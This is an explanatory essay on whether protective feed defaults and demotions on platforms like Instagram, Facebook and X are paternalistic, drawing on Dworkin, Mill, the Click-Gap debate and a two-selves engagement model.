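# Paternalism in social media feeds: do protective defaults take agency away from users?

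## What is a protective default, and what do paternalism and agency mean?

A protective default is a setting that a social media platform chooses, or a law requires, to keep users from harm. It applies to everyone who doesn't change it. Many of these settings affect the feed, the ordered stream of posts a user sees on opening an app. They may keep political posts out unless the user asks for them, or give teenagers a stricter version of the service. Critics call this paternalism, which roughly means acting for people's own good without regard to their wishes. Defenders reply that many users would want the protection if they thought about it, and that users can often switch it off.

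Instagram introduced one such setting in early 2024. Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and Threads, wrote in a blog post of February 9 that Instagram would stop recommending political content from accounts that a user does not follow. The post made no headlines, according to The Markup (2024), a technology news site, and the change drew wide attention only in the second half of March, when users began to warn one another about it. WHYY's *Meta is limiting how much political content users see*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how users found that their default now limited anything likely to mention governments, elections or social topics. Meta said users had asked to see less politics, according to the Washington Examiner's *Instagram rolls out hidden setting that limits political content*.

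A user who follows her friends and a few bands might have seen posts about a local election through Instagram's recommendations. After the change, Instagram no longer recommends those posts to her. She still sees posts from accounts she follows, and she can turn the limit off if she knows about it, but Meta did not ask her before applying it.

### How ranking and demotion work

A platform has far more posts than anyone can read. Ranking is the scoring that decides which of them appear and in what order. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025), a philosophical article on recommendation and authenticity, describes the process in four stages, following the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Software first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows what may be millions of posts to about 500 that might interest the user. Next it scores each of these by how engaging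 the user is likely to find it. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes much the same sequence, also with about 500 posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the published ranking code of X, formerly Twitter, and put its pool at a larger 1,700 or so posts. For each post, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as a like, a reply or a repost.

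The score is a weighted sum of these predictions. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

In a simplified formula that Brown reprints, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a user will like post A, a 10% chance of a comment and a 5% chance of a share. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives post A a score of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. If the predictions for post B are 30%, 10% and 1%, its score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, so post A appears above post B in the user's feed.

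Now suppose the platform's systems classify A as probably misleading. Demotion means lowering a post's score so that fewer people see it, without removing it. A demotion factor of 0.5 lowers A's score from 10 to 5, so B, still at 7, now comes first. Anyone can still read A on its author's page, but a user who looks at a few posts and closes the app may never reach it, and her screen doesn't show that A originally had the higher score.

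Any factor below 0.7 would have changed the order in this example. X's published code uses the same kind of multiplier, though not for protection. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply. Applying one of these to A would lower its score to 7.5, still ahead of B, while applying both (a factor of 0.5625) would lower it to about 5.6, behind B. Bekavac and Mayer caution that these values come from the published code and that X may run different ones.

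A post can score low because of a prediction about the user or a judgment about the post itself. According to its public description, X's algorithm gives negative weights to the chance that a user will block, mute or report. Social Media Today lists the 2026 values, including −234 for a report and −59 for a mute, so a predicted 1% chance of a report lowers a post's score by 2.34 points. That penalty depends on what the user will probably do. The formula in Brown's article also subtracts points for the probability that a post is clickbait or low-quality news, which doesn't depend on who is reading.

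According to *Types of Content We Demote*, Meta reduces the distribution of problematic or low-quality content "for everyone", and makes borderline material, such as profanity or gory images, less visible to people who prefer not to see it. The worry about paternalism applies mainly to the reductions made for everyone, because a personalised penalty is at least an estimate of what the user wants, even if a poor one.

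### From warnings to removal

Demotion is one of several protective measures, which differ in how much choice they leave users. The table lists them from most choice to least.

| Measure | What the platform does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adds a label to the post | Read and share the post as before |
| Friction | Adds a step, such as a screen to tap through | Reach the post with a little more effort |
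| Changeable default | Filters or lowers posts until the user changes a setting | Opt out, if she knows that the setting exists |
| Fixed demotion | Lowers the score and offers no setting | Search for the post or visit the author's page |
| Locked setting | Applies a filter that the user cannot loosen alone | Ask a parent, or prove her age |
| Removal | Takes the post down | Look for it somewhere else |

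A measure can move along this scale. For years Facebook lowered posts in the feed that its fact-checking partners had flagged, and users could not change this. In 2023 it made that demotion a default that users could change. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, they could choose "reduce more", choose "don't reduce" or leave the setting as it was. The US watchdog group Media Matters noted that those who chose "don't reduce" still saw a warning label on debunked posts, which is a milder measure than demotion.

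Meta has also described a broader control, called "Reduce", over how strongly Facebook demotes problematic or low-quality content in general. The company's June 2026 list of Feed controls does not include it. Meta does offer a separate chronological feed of followed accounts. Demotion lowers a post's ranking score, and this feed doesn't use one, so users willing to give up the ranked feed can avoid even demotions they can't adjust.

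Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, a log of changes to its demotion rules, shows that the company has both tightened and relaxed its treatment of content. In December 2021 the company noted that it now removed content about violence-inducing conspiracy networks instead of only reducing its reach. By June 2023 it had stopped demoting borderline posts about vaccines, and in July 2025 it dropped fourteen guidelines, including the one on sensationalist health content. A borderline vaccine post could lose reach in one quarter and keep it in the next without any change in what its readers wanted.

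Locked settings are mostly for minors. Meta places teenagers on Instagram in a "13+" content setting that they cannot loosen without a parent's permission. Locked settings also affect some adults because platforms increasingly guess users' ages. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes software that looks for accounts that seem to belong to teenagers and restricts them even if they list an adult birthday. The software had restricted millions of accounts in four countries before Meta extended it to the EU and Brazil, and MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026) reported a worldwide expansion in November 2026. The OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025) records that YouTube's system wrongly classed some adults as minors and required extra verification to restore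 their access.

The order in the table does not reflect how visible each measure is to users. A reader can see a warning label and disagree with it, but a demotion leaves no trace in her feed, so she does not know to object. Demotion is still milder than removal in one sense, because she can still find the post.

### Dworkin's definition of paternalism

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who sets it out in *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that X does something, Z, that affects Y. X acts paternalistically if three conditions hold:

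1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X's only reason is the belief that Z will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's good.

A seat-belt law meets the first condition because the state threatens drivers with a fine. It meets the second for any driver who has not agreed to it. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because legislators may also have wanted to reduce hospital costs or protect passengers whom an unbelted person could hit in a crash. If so, they did not act only for the driver's good, and under a strict reading of the definition their law is not paternalistic. Dworkin himself asks whether the third condition is too strong. It seems more useful to say that such a law is paternalistic to the extent that its justification rests on the driver's own safety, and that a driver who objects is owed an answer on that part.

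Dworkin distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against it. His second condition requires only the former, so it still holds when a person does not know what is happening and therefore neither consents nor refuses. The Instagram user was in that position until she found the setting. Meta explained that users had asked for less politics, but a request from some users is not consent from the rest.

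Dworkin's clear cases of interference include some that involve no force, such as lying and withholding information that a person has a right to have. Some philosophers reserve the word paternalism for coercion by the state, so on their view no platform could be paternalistic. Dworkin also describes a broader view that includes hospitals, other institutions and private individuals, and the dispute over feeds only makes sense on that view.

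### Mill, and soft and hard paternalism

Much of the case against paternalism goes back to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to keep him from harming other people. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is "not a sufficient warrant". Mill thought that people generally know their own good better than the state does, and that a way of living has value partly because the person chose it. He exempted anyone below the legal age of adulthood. A paternalist has to justify intervening to protect an adult of sound mind, but when the person is a child, whoever objects to the protection has to make the case.

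Even Mill allowed some interference with adults. His example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A bystander who cannot warn him may hold him back, because he presumably does not want to fall into the river. Soft paternalism permits such interference only to find out whether the person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. If the man knows the bridge is damaged and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist holds that it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

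The distinction between soft and hard paternalism sorts protective measures fairly well. Someone who believes an invented story and shares it is like the man who does not know about the bridge, and a warning label is usually enough to correct the mistake. If she has read the fact-check and still wants to see such stories, perhaps because she studies them or distrusts the fact-checkers, continuing to demote them for her own good would require a hard paternalist's argument. Facebook's 2023 setting, which let users decline the demotion but kept the label, came close to what a soft paternalist would design. Its weakness was that Facebook indefinitely filtered the feeds of users who had made no choice because they had never heard of the setting, and nobody was trying to find out what they knew or wanted.

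Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't wear a seat belt, a law that makes him wear one serves his own goal. A motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair to a lower risk of injury has a different goal, and a law that makes him wear a helmet for his own sake overrules it. Similarly, a platform serves users' own goals when it ranks clickbait lower for people who regret clicking on it, but overrules their goals when it ranks celebrity gossip lower because it thinks people ought to read something better.

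### Liberty, autonomy and agency

Dworkin's first condition mentions liberty and autonomy together, but a person can have one without the other. Liberty concerns which options are open to her and whether anyone will stop or punish her for taking them. Autonomy concerns whether the beliefs and desires she acts on are her own, in the sense that she can endorse them on reflection.

Brown explains the idea using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. Brown's own example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. Nobody forces her to go to the office, so her liberty is intact, yet she spends her days acting on a desire she does not endorse. On a smaller scale, a social media user may freely click on every headline about a faded film star, yet wish she had less of a taste for them. Brown discusses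 this gap between impulse and endorsed desire as a matter of authenticity, but most accounts of autonomy are about the same gap.

Demoting a post hardly limits a user's liberty, since she can still look it up and read it. It could support her autonomy if the post is something she would rather not be drawn to. It could also damage her autonomy, because someone else is shaping what she comes to know and care about by a method she cannot see and so cannot accept or reject.

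Agency is the power to decide and act for oneself. For feeds, it means power over what one sees, though usage varies. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) calls power over the feed "control" and keeps "agency" for power over the rest of one's life, such as finding a job or an education. This distinction helps with one of the paper's own examples, in which a user asks for dieting videos, the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder, and research shows that such videos are bad for people with her condition. Is it reasonable, or even obligatory, to refuse her? Refusing takes away some of her control, but complying may worsen an illness that takes away much more of her agency. A soft paternalist would want to know how much her request is due to the illness, which a platform has little means of finding out.

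### Why every feed has a default

A platform can't avoid making choices for its users by declining to protect them, because it still has to put their posts in some order. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) separates two steps in X's scoring. The first is predicting how a user will react, which is a forecasting task. The second is setting how much each reaction counts, which is "a judgment made by the platform". X chose a weight of 13.5 for a reply in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026, and facts about users didn't determine either choice.

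The earlier example of two posts shows how little a protective measure can differ from an ordinary adjustment. Instead of halving A's score, the platform could cut the weight of a share from 10 to 2. A would then score 6 and B 6.2, so B would still come first. A chronological feed uses no weights, but it favours accounts that post often, and someone has to decide whether it or the ranked feed appears when the app opens.

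The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend libertarian paternalism, which steers people toward what is good for them but leaves them free to opt out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely than others, so a decision about the arrangement is inevitable. Stray and colleagues reach a related conclusion from engineering. They argue that a rule against showing false news doesn't determine which true stories to show, so a system designed to avoid bad content also needs a standard for what is good.

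The argument is sound. A platform must have a default, and it is answerable for that default whether the setting exposes people to harm or shields them from it. But this doesn't make all reasons for choosing a default equivalent. A platform can pick the setting it expects a user to want, or one it considers better for her than what she wants. Under Dworkin's third condition, that difference in reasons matters to whether the choice is paternalistic.

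Removing a protective default does not return the decision to the user either. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would treat political content more like other content and might again recommend it from accounts people do not follow. According to a May 2025 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), Facebook users who want less political content can turn off the default. An Instagram user who never opened her settings lost political recommendations in 2024 and became eligible for them again in 2025 without choosing either change.

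## Is it paternalism when a platform ranks harmful posts lower for its users' good?

Philosophers have debated this question using the example of Click-Gap, a ranking signal Facebook announced in April 2019. It lowered the ranking of links to websites that got far more traffic from Facebook than from the rest of the web. Facebook hoped that users would see less false news and clickbait. Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, argue that the change was both paternalistic and right. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, agrees that users have no complaint against Click-Gap, but denies that it was paternalistic and thinks the word distracts from what matters.

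### How Click-Gap worked

The announcement, *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019), describes Click-Gap, a signal based on the web graph. The web graph is a map of the internet in which sites with many links to and from other sites are near the centre and sites with few links are at the edges. Click-Gap looked for sites that received more clicks from Facebook than their place on the map would suggest. The philosophers use a simpler version, which compares clicks from Facebook with clicks from everywhere else. Some invented monthly figures show how this version works.

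| Site | Clicks from Facebook | Clicks from elsewhere | Facebook clicks per outside click |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 |
| Site that invents news | 1,500,000 | 30,000 | 50 |
| Village newsletter | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |

Suppose Facebook demotes any site with more than ten Facebook clicks per outside click. The newspaper gets more Facebook clicks than the other two sites, but it gets four times as many clicks from elsewhere as from Facebook, so it wouldn't be demoted. The site that invents news would lose reach, but so would the village newsletter, even if everything in it is true, because most of its readers find it through a Facebook group. If Facebook instead subtracted outside clicks from Facebook clicks and demoted sites with a gap above 100,000, the newsletter, with a gap of 3,800, wouldn't be demoted. The announcement doesn't give a formula or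 a threshold.

Click-Gap was thus a proxy that could demote a story without anyone checking whether it was true. Donohue expects such a proxy to track fake news at least roughly, but accepts that it may favour mainstream outlets over small or independent ones. The Western Journal, a conservative American news site, complained that Facebook was demoting pages that users already wanted to follow. The site had a stake as a publisher, but its complaint is accurate for anyone who had followed such a page. Facebook applied the signal to all users, whatever their preferences, for six years, until Meta dropped it and thirteen other guidelines in July 2025.

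### A definition that covers Click-Gap

Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, and Castro and colleagues find that Click-Gap interferes with neither for readers. Readers can still post the same things and follow the same people as before. Some may dislike the new feed, but disliking it doesn't limit what they can do.

Castro and colleagues also argue that demoting false stories can protect users' autonomy. Most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so someone who distrusts vaccines because an invented story looked like news probably could not endorse that belief if she knew where it came from. Demoting the story keeps her from acquiring a belief that isn't really hers. Some people may want to oppose vaccines regardless of the truth, perhaps because they value belonging to a community of sceptics more than being right. Castro and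 colleagues reply that moving a few links lower is too mild an intervention to change those people's minds.

This argument works for the invented story but not for the village newsletter. If Click-Gap ranks an accurate report about the village's water supply so low that a reader never sees it, she misses information she would have been glad to have. Whether the signal supports autonomy therefore depends on how often it is right, and Castro and colleagues give no figure for that.

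In a later version of the argument, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*, concede that Click-Gap interferes with the freedom of people who publish low-quality content. But Facebook does this to protect readers, not the publishers themselves, so Dworkin's conditions never all hold for the same person.

The three philosophers still think Click-Gap is paternalistic, so they conclude that the definition is wrong. Their main counterexample comes from the philosopher Shane Ryan. A mother knows her son's first apartment has no smoke alarm. If she suggested that he get one, he would agree but never do it, and if she offered to buy him one, he would be too proud to accept. So she buys one and hands it to him. She has not restricted him or manipulated his beliefs, yet her behaviour seems paternalistic. Ryan also describes a Victorian wife who is happy for her husband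 to make her decisions. The husband seems paternalistic even though she consents, which suggests that a lack of consent isn't essential either.

Castro and colleagues therefore adopt Ryan's definition and adapt it to beliefs. A company acts with epistemic paternalism toward a user if it meets two conditions:

- **Insensitivity:** it acts regardless of what it believes her wishes to be.
- **Expected improvement:** it acts just because it judges that she will or may be epistemically better off.

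Being epistemically better off means improving in at least one epistemic respect, such as the ratio of true beliefs to false ones, without getting worse in any other. It needs its own definition because knowing more doesn't always make life better. Someone who learns how a film ends before watching it gains a true belief but enjoys the film less.

Castro and colleagues argue that Click-Gap meets the expected improvement condition by citing Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, who described the fight against false news as a way to keep people informed and compared Facebook's responsibility to that of teachers. Mosseri wrote this in April 2017, two years before Click-Gap, so it is evidence of the company's general aims, not of its reasons for this change. They argue that Click-Gap also meets the insensitivity condition because Facebook was under pressure from governments and the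 public, and would not have changed course if it had learned that users disliked the measure.

Facebook's statements in 2019 suggest otherwise. Rosen and Lyons wrote that people often told the company they disliked misinformation and clickbait. Lyons told journalists that the signal would help fight content "that people don't want to see" (Ingram and Collins, 2019, *Facebook's battle against disinformation adds a new weapon*). Donohue observes in a footnote that if Facebook made the change because users wanted it, it did not act regardless of their wishes. But a company has an obvious interest in saying that its users asked for something, and none of these statements establishes what Facebook would have done if users had objected. The removal of Click-Gap in 2025 doesn't establish this either, because Meta gave no reason for it in its log of changes.

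### Could anyone reasonably reject the change?

Castro and colleagues hold that a measure can be paternalistic without being wrong. To decide whether it is wrong, they use a test inspired by the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which a change is permissible if it doesn't expose anyone to treatment that they could reasonably reject. They consider whether the change harms anyone, whether it respects people as persons, and how strong the reasons for it are. They apply the test to two other Facebook decisions before turning to Click-Gap.

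In April 2018 Facebook closed its Events API, an interface that let apps see the events a user was hosting or attending, for instance to add them to her calendar. It also let apps see private information about people who had not agreed to share it. Users lost a convenience, and app developers would have to meet stricter requirements to regain access. But users could still add events to their calendars by hand, and the closure protected other people's privacy. Castro and colleagues conclude that nobody could reasonably reject the closure.

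The other case is the emotional contagion experiment. For one week in 2012, Facebook filtered posts with positive emotional content out of some users' feeds and posts with negative content out of others'. The 689,003 users in the experiment did not know about it. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread between people through the feed without their being aware of it. Critics feared that Facebook had harmed users with depression, and Castro and colleagues accept that it may have. Their main objection is that Facebook used people without giving them a chance to consent. Facebook also had weak reasons for doing so, because it was acting out of curiosity and not to protect anyone. It had about a billion users at the time and could have asked for volunteers.

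Users may know that web companies constantly run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different groups and keeps the one that works better. Castro and colleagues argue that each version in such a test is a candidate for adoption. Facebook had no plan to adopt a feed without cheerful posts, so even a user who expected A/B tests would not have expected this experiment.

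The experiment and Click-Gap are technically similar, since in both Facebook made some posts harder to see for people who had not agreed to it. Castro and colleagues argue that the two differ morally because the experiment used people, while Click-Gap merely affected them. On their account, using someone means intending her presence or participation to help achieve one's end. The experiment could produce a result only if its subjects reacted to their altered feeds, whereas Click-Gap needed nothing from a reader who wanted to see the demoted links. They add that Facebook had been open about its campaign against fake news. That openness counts for something, but Facebook briefed journalists rather than asking users to agree.

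Castro and colleagues conclude that no user could reasonably reject Click-Gap, because it neither harms nor uses her and leaves her liberty and autonomy intact. People who spread fake news lose some reach, but they can still promote their causes more honestly. In favour of the change, Castro and colleagues cite the illness that vaccine hesitancy causes and a fall of about 75% in the sharing of fake news after Facebook banned it from advertisements in 2016. They think Facebook is obliged, not just permitted, to adopt measures like Click-Gap.

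They leave out honest publishers whom the proxy demotes by mistake. The editor of the village newsletter has spread no misinformation, so she would be right to be annoyed if told that she can still promote her work by more honest means. She could reasonably reject Click-Gap unless Facebook gave her some way to appeal.

The benefits of ranking harmful posts lower are also uncertain. Evidence from advertising bans may not apply to demotion, and a drop in sharing doesn't show that users' beliefs changed. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested a measure closer to Click-Gap in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. They cut consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on any of the many outcomes they studied. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media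 is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney cautions that this meant removing only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, for three months. He adds that Facebook's emergency election measures were already reducing falsehoods for everyone during that time.

The experiment weakens the claim that Facebook had a duty to adopt Click-Gap, though it doesn't show that Click-Gap was useless. If a demotion takes almost nothing away from readers, a small benefit may be enough to permit it, but showing that a platform has a duty to adopt it requires stronger evidence that people would be worse off without it.

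### Donohue's objection to judging by motive

Donohue imagines a company called MetaE that takes the charge of paternalism seriously. Its ethics committee is considering whether to recommend Click-Gap. The committee wants users to be better informed and is ignoring their preferences, so the measure is paternalistic. The committee could avoid paternalism by letting every user refuse the change, or by ceasing to care about users and adopting the same measure out of self-interest. Donohue calls the second option absurd advice, because technology companies ought to care more about their users' well-being.

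The word "just" in the expected-improvement condition causes a related problem. Donohue thinks it very unlikely that Facebook adopted Click-Gap only to improve what its users know. If Facebook also hoped to make money, the measure was not paternalistic under the definition, even if the company consulted no one.

A platform's stated motives can also change. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) gave three kinds of reason for demoting content: users dislike it, it rewards publishers for poor work, or it is bad for the community. It listed a signal like Click-Gap under users' dislikes. By September 2021, according to the list in Neowin's *Here is the type of content Facebook demotes on its platform*, the company had moved Click-Gap to incentives for publishers. It had also moved misinformation there, from the good of the community. A user whose feed lost the same links in both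 years would have had trouble telling whether the demotion was paternalistic.

Donohue's counterexample to Ryan's definition is a driver who stops at a red light solely because the pedestrian in front of the car will be better off alive. The driver doesn't care what the pedestrian would prefer. The case meets both of Ryan's conditions, but it would be odd to call the driver paternalistic. This seems right, and it suggests that removing interference from the definition makes many ordinary decent acts count as paternalism.

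She also doubts that a company could justifiably treat users paternalistically, even if Click-Gap did fit the definition. The most widely accepted cases of paternalism involve a parent or another caregiver, and a for-profit company doesn't have that relationship with its users. Mosseri's comparison with teachers does little to justify paternalism by Facebook, because a school gives a teacher the job of instructing particular students and can dismiss one who does it badly, while nobody gave Facebook the job of educating its users.

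Rubel and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that their view gives companies absurd advice. They write that a measure should be judged by values such as well-being, autonomy and freedom, not by whether it is paternalistic, so MetaE's committee would gain nothing by changing its motives. Donohue foresees this reply and asks why anyone should then bother to establish that a measure is paternalistic. Rubel and colleagues could say that the label identifies a person to whom the company owes an explanation. If Facebook demotes a story for a reader's own sake, she can ask why her own judgment wasn't good enough.

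They could handle mixed motives by replacing "just because" with "partly because". A company that wanted both better-informed users and higher profits would then be paternalistic to the extent that it acted for the users' good, much like the legislators behind a seat-belt law. But this change would not help with the driver at the red light. For that, they would have to restore some requirement of interference, and would again need to explain how Click-Gap interferes with readers.

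### Who is entitled to decide?

Donohue would rather ask whose decision it is. For example, if she makes her son James wear a coat to school when it is 16°F (about −9°C), calling her paternalistic seems beside the point. If she insists on a blue coat when a red one would be just as warm, she seems controlling. In both cases she may be ignoring his wishes for what she thinks is his own good, but keeping him warm is her responsibility, while the colour is up to him. Each person has what Donohue calls a sphere of legitimate agency, the matters that are properly theirs to decide. Paternalism is troubling when someone substitutes their own judgment inside another person's sphere, which shows a lack of respect for that person as an agent.

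Donohue gives three reasons, which she calls tentative, for thinking that users and society share the decision about how to order Facebook's feed, even though the company built and runs it. First, about seven in ten American adults used Facebook in 2021, and society has a claim to take part in decisions with so much influence on what people believe and value. Second, some people can keep in touch with certain relatives, or reach certain customers, only on Facebook, and the company benefits from this dependence. Third, users signed up for one service and helped make it a success, so they should have a voice when the company changes it.

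These reasons support claims by different groups. Size supports a claim by the public, which it might exercise through legislators or regulators, while dependence and past contribution support a claim by users. The public and users could easily disagree. For example, voters might want Facebook to demote health rumours heavily, while a particular user wants to see them. Donohue does not say whose claim should prevail.

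She does not think users are strictly entitled to opt out of changes like Click-Gap. No earlier version of the feed was a neutral baseline they had a right to keep, and opt-outs could defeat a measure meant to slow the spread of falsehoods. She thinks users have a more general complaint, which is that they have too little control over their own feeds and no say in the algorithm.

Castro and colleagues could accept much of this. They say their list of considerations is incomplete and leaves out justice and special relationships. A user might accept Click-Gap and still reasonably reject an arrangement in which the company makes every such decision alone. Castro and colleagues could also point out that whoever decides, whether a regulator or an assembly of users, would still have to weigh the newsletter editor's lost readers against the harm done by false stories, and that the reasonable-rejection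 test gives them a way to do it.

The two sides disagree more deeply about autonomy. Donohue imagines someone who only ever hears true information. Castro and colleagues' account implies that this could support that person's autonomy, because they could endorse every belief they formed. Donohue thinks it might still wrong them by limiting their access to other views, including false ones. Donohue's position better fits the case of a woman who reads a conspiracy site to argue with her brother about it. She believes none of it, so demoting the site doesn't save her from any false beliefs and only makes it harder for her to do something she had decided to do.

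### When the harm falls on other people

Her brother's case might be different if he is deciding whether to vaccinate his daughter. Suppose he believes an invented story and decides not to. The girl catches measles and infects a baby too young for the vaccine. A platform that demotes the story for the baby's sake is not acting for the father's good, so it doesn't need a paternalist justification. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others. The father's consent also matters less, because he can accept risks for himself but not for someone else's baby.

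Castro and colleagues appeal both to users' own good and to the protection of other people. They write that users who adopt unwarranted beliefs have a strong claim against Facebook doing nothing, and that people who fall ill because of vaccine hesitancy do too. The second claim would stand even if paternalism were always wrong. Their example of an obviously acceptable change, closing the Events API, is also justified by the protection of other people.

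This argument does not cover every demotion. Demoting a post protects people other than its publisher, but it can still be paternalistic toward readers who want to see it. A ban on selling cigarettes also restricts one group to protect another, and a smoker who knows the risks can still object that it overrules her choice. A reader who knows that a miracle cure is nonsense but enjoys reading about it can make the same objection when a platform hides an article on it for her benefit. If the article deceives her, a soft paternalist can justify stepping in. Demotion avoids the issue of paternalism altogether only when it prevents harm to people who did not choose to read the post.

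Even then, the platform has to catch the material that does the harm. In his article for UTS, Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading content about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the content they did flag. Protecting the baby is just as good a reason to demote the unflagged stories, but a demotion based on fact-checks misses them. A traffic-based signal might catch some, but it would also make more mistakes like the one with the newsletter.

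How many protective measures does the harm-to-others argument cover? In September 2021, Facebook published a full list of the content it demoted, with 28 categories by the count in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* (Tobitt, 2021). *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (Stepanov, 2021), the company's post about the list, gives three principal reasons for demotion, and Neowin reports how many categories came under each.

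| Stated reason | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users dislike the content | 12 | Clickbait, low-quality videos, sensationalist health posts |
| Creators need better incentives | 9 | Click-Gap, fact-checked misinformation, unoriginal news |
| The community should be safer | 7 | Probable rule violations, suspicious virality, unsafe reporting about suicide |

Facebook's own sorting put seven of the list's 28 categories under safety. Two of the seven, links to sexual or shocking pages and unsafe reporting about suicide, mainly protect the person looking at the content. Four categories under other headings deal with false or unreliable information, which can harm third parties: fact-checked misinformation, sensationalist health posts, Click-Gap and posts from broadly untrusted publishers. Leaving out the two and adding the four gives nine categories, about a third of the list, that address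 harm to third parties. That count is generous, since many false stories endanger nobody.

According to Meta's log, the company had withdrawn, merged or personalised 24 of the list's 28 categories by July 2025. The remaining four were clickbait, engagement bait (posts that fish for likes and comments), fact-checked misinformation and content that probably breaks the rules. Harm to others could justify ranking much of the content in the last two categories lower, but it has little to do with clickbait.

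Some of the changes are hard to reconcile with a concern for third parties. In 2021 Facebook demoted borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, to make the community safer. Since October 2023 the ranking of this content, which according to Meta includes borderline hate speech, has depended on each user's preferences. That may suit users whether or not they dislike such content, but it does little for the people the posts attack. The 2023 setting that let users decline the demotion of fact-checked stories raises the same difficulty. Giving readers this choice makes sense if the demotion protects them, but not if it protects someone else, such as a baby who could catch measles.

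Platforms continue to add demotions that cover both harm to the user and harm to others. In December 2026 Facebook changed its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI-generated content, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Someone who mistakes a synthetic flood video for a real one may only be embarrassed later, or she may share it and send her neighbours onto the road in a panic.

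Instagram's limit on political recommendations is much harder to defend as a way to protect other people. A post about a local election does not usually endanger anyone, so the case for the default depends on whether users wanted less politics, as Meta said they did.

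## Do people's clicks show what they want?

Meta defended the Instagram limit by saying that users had asked for less politics. But a platform that ranks by engagement also has evidence of what users want in its records of what they clicked on and how long they watched. If people clicked on political posts and also asked for fewer of them, their clicks conflicted with their requests. Supporters of protective defaults usually assume that the clicks were misleading. Many economists start from the opposite assumption, called revealed preference, that people's choices show what they want. On that assumption, a platform that ranks by engagement gives people what they want, and one that demotes a popular post needs to justify doing so.

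### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The guest may love chips and want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how many chips are gone will refill the bowl in either case.

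Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After that, whenever a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self can end the session only after a post that doesn't have this appeal. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested.
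- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one post takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of them brings her a net gain of v − W. In the second phase she keeps scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. These bring her nothing, and each costs her W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

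session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self doesn't open the app if the considered value would be negative. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants to see ten posts on average. The table shows what happens as the platform picks increasingly moreish posts.

| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Posts she wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Considered value |
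|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises from 10 posts to 14 while the value to the user falls from 5 to 1. In the last row, nine extra posts would take away more value than the first ten provide, so she quits. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement and then lose her without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks when the user gets nothing out of her visit. Here that happens when p is 5/6 and the average session is 15 posts.

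Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If better posts kept the reflective self interested for 13 posts instead of 10, with p at zero, the considered value would rise from 5 to 6.5. The platform would record an average of 13 posts, the same as in the third row of the table, where the value is 2. It can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

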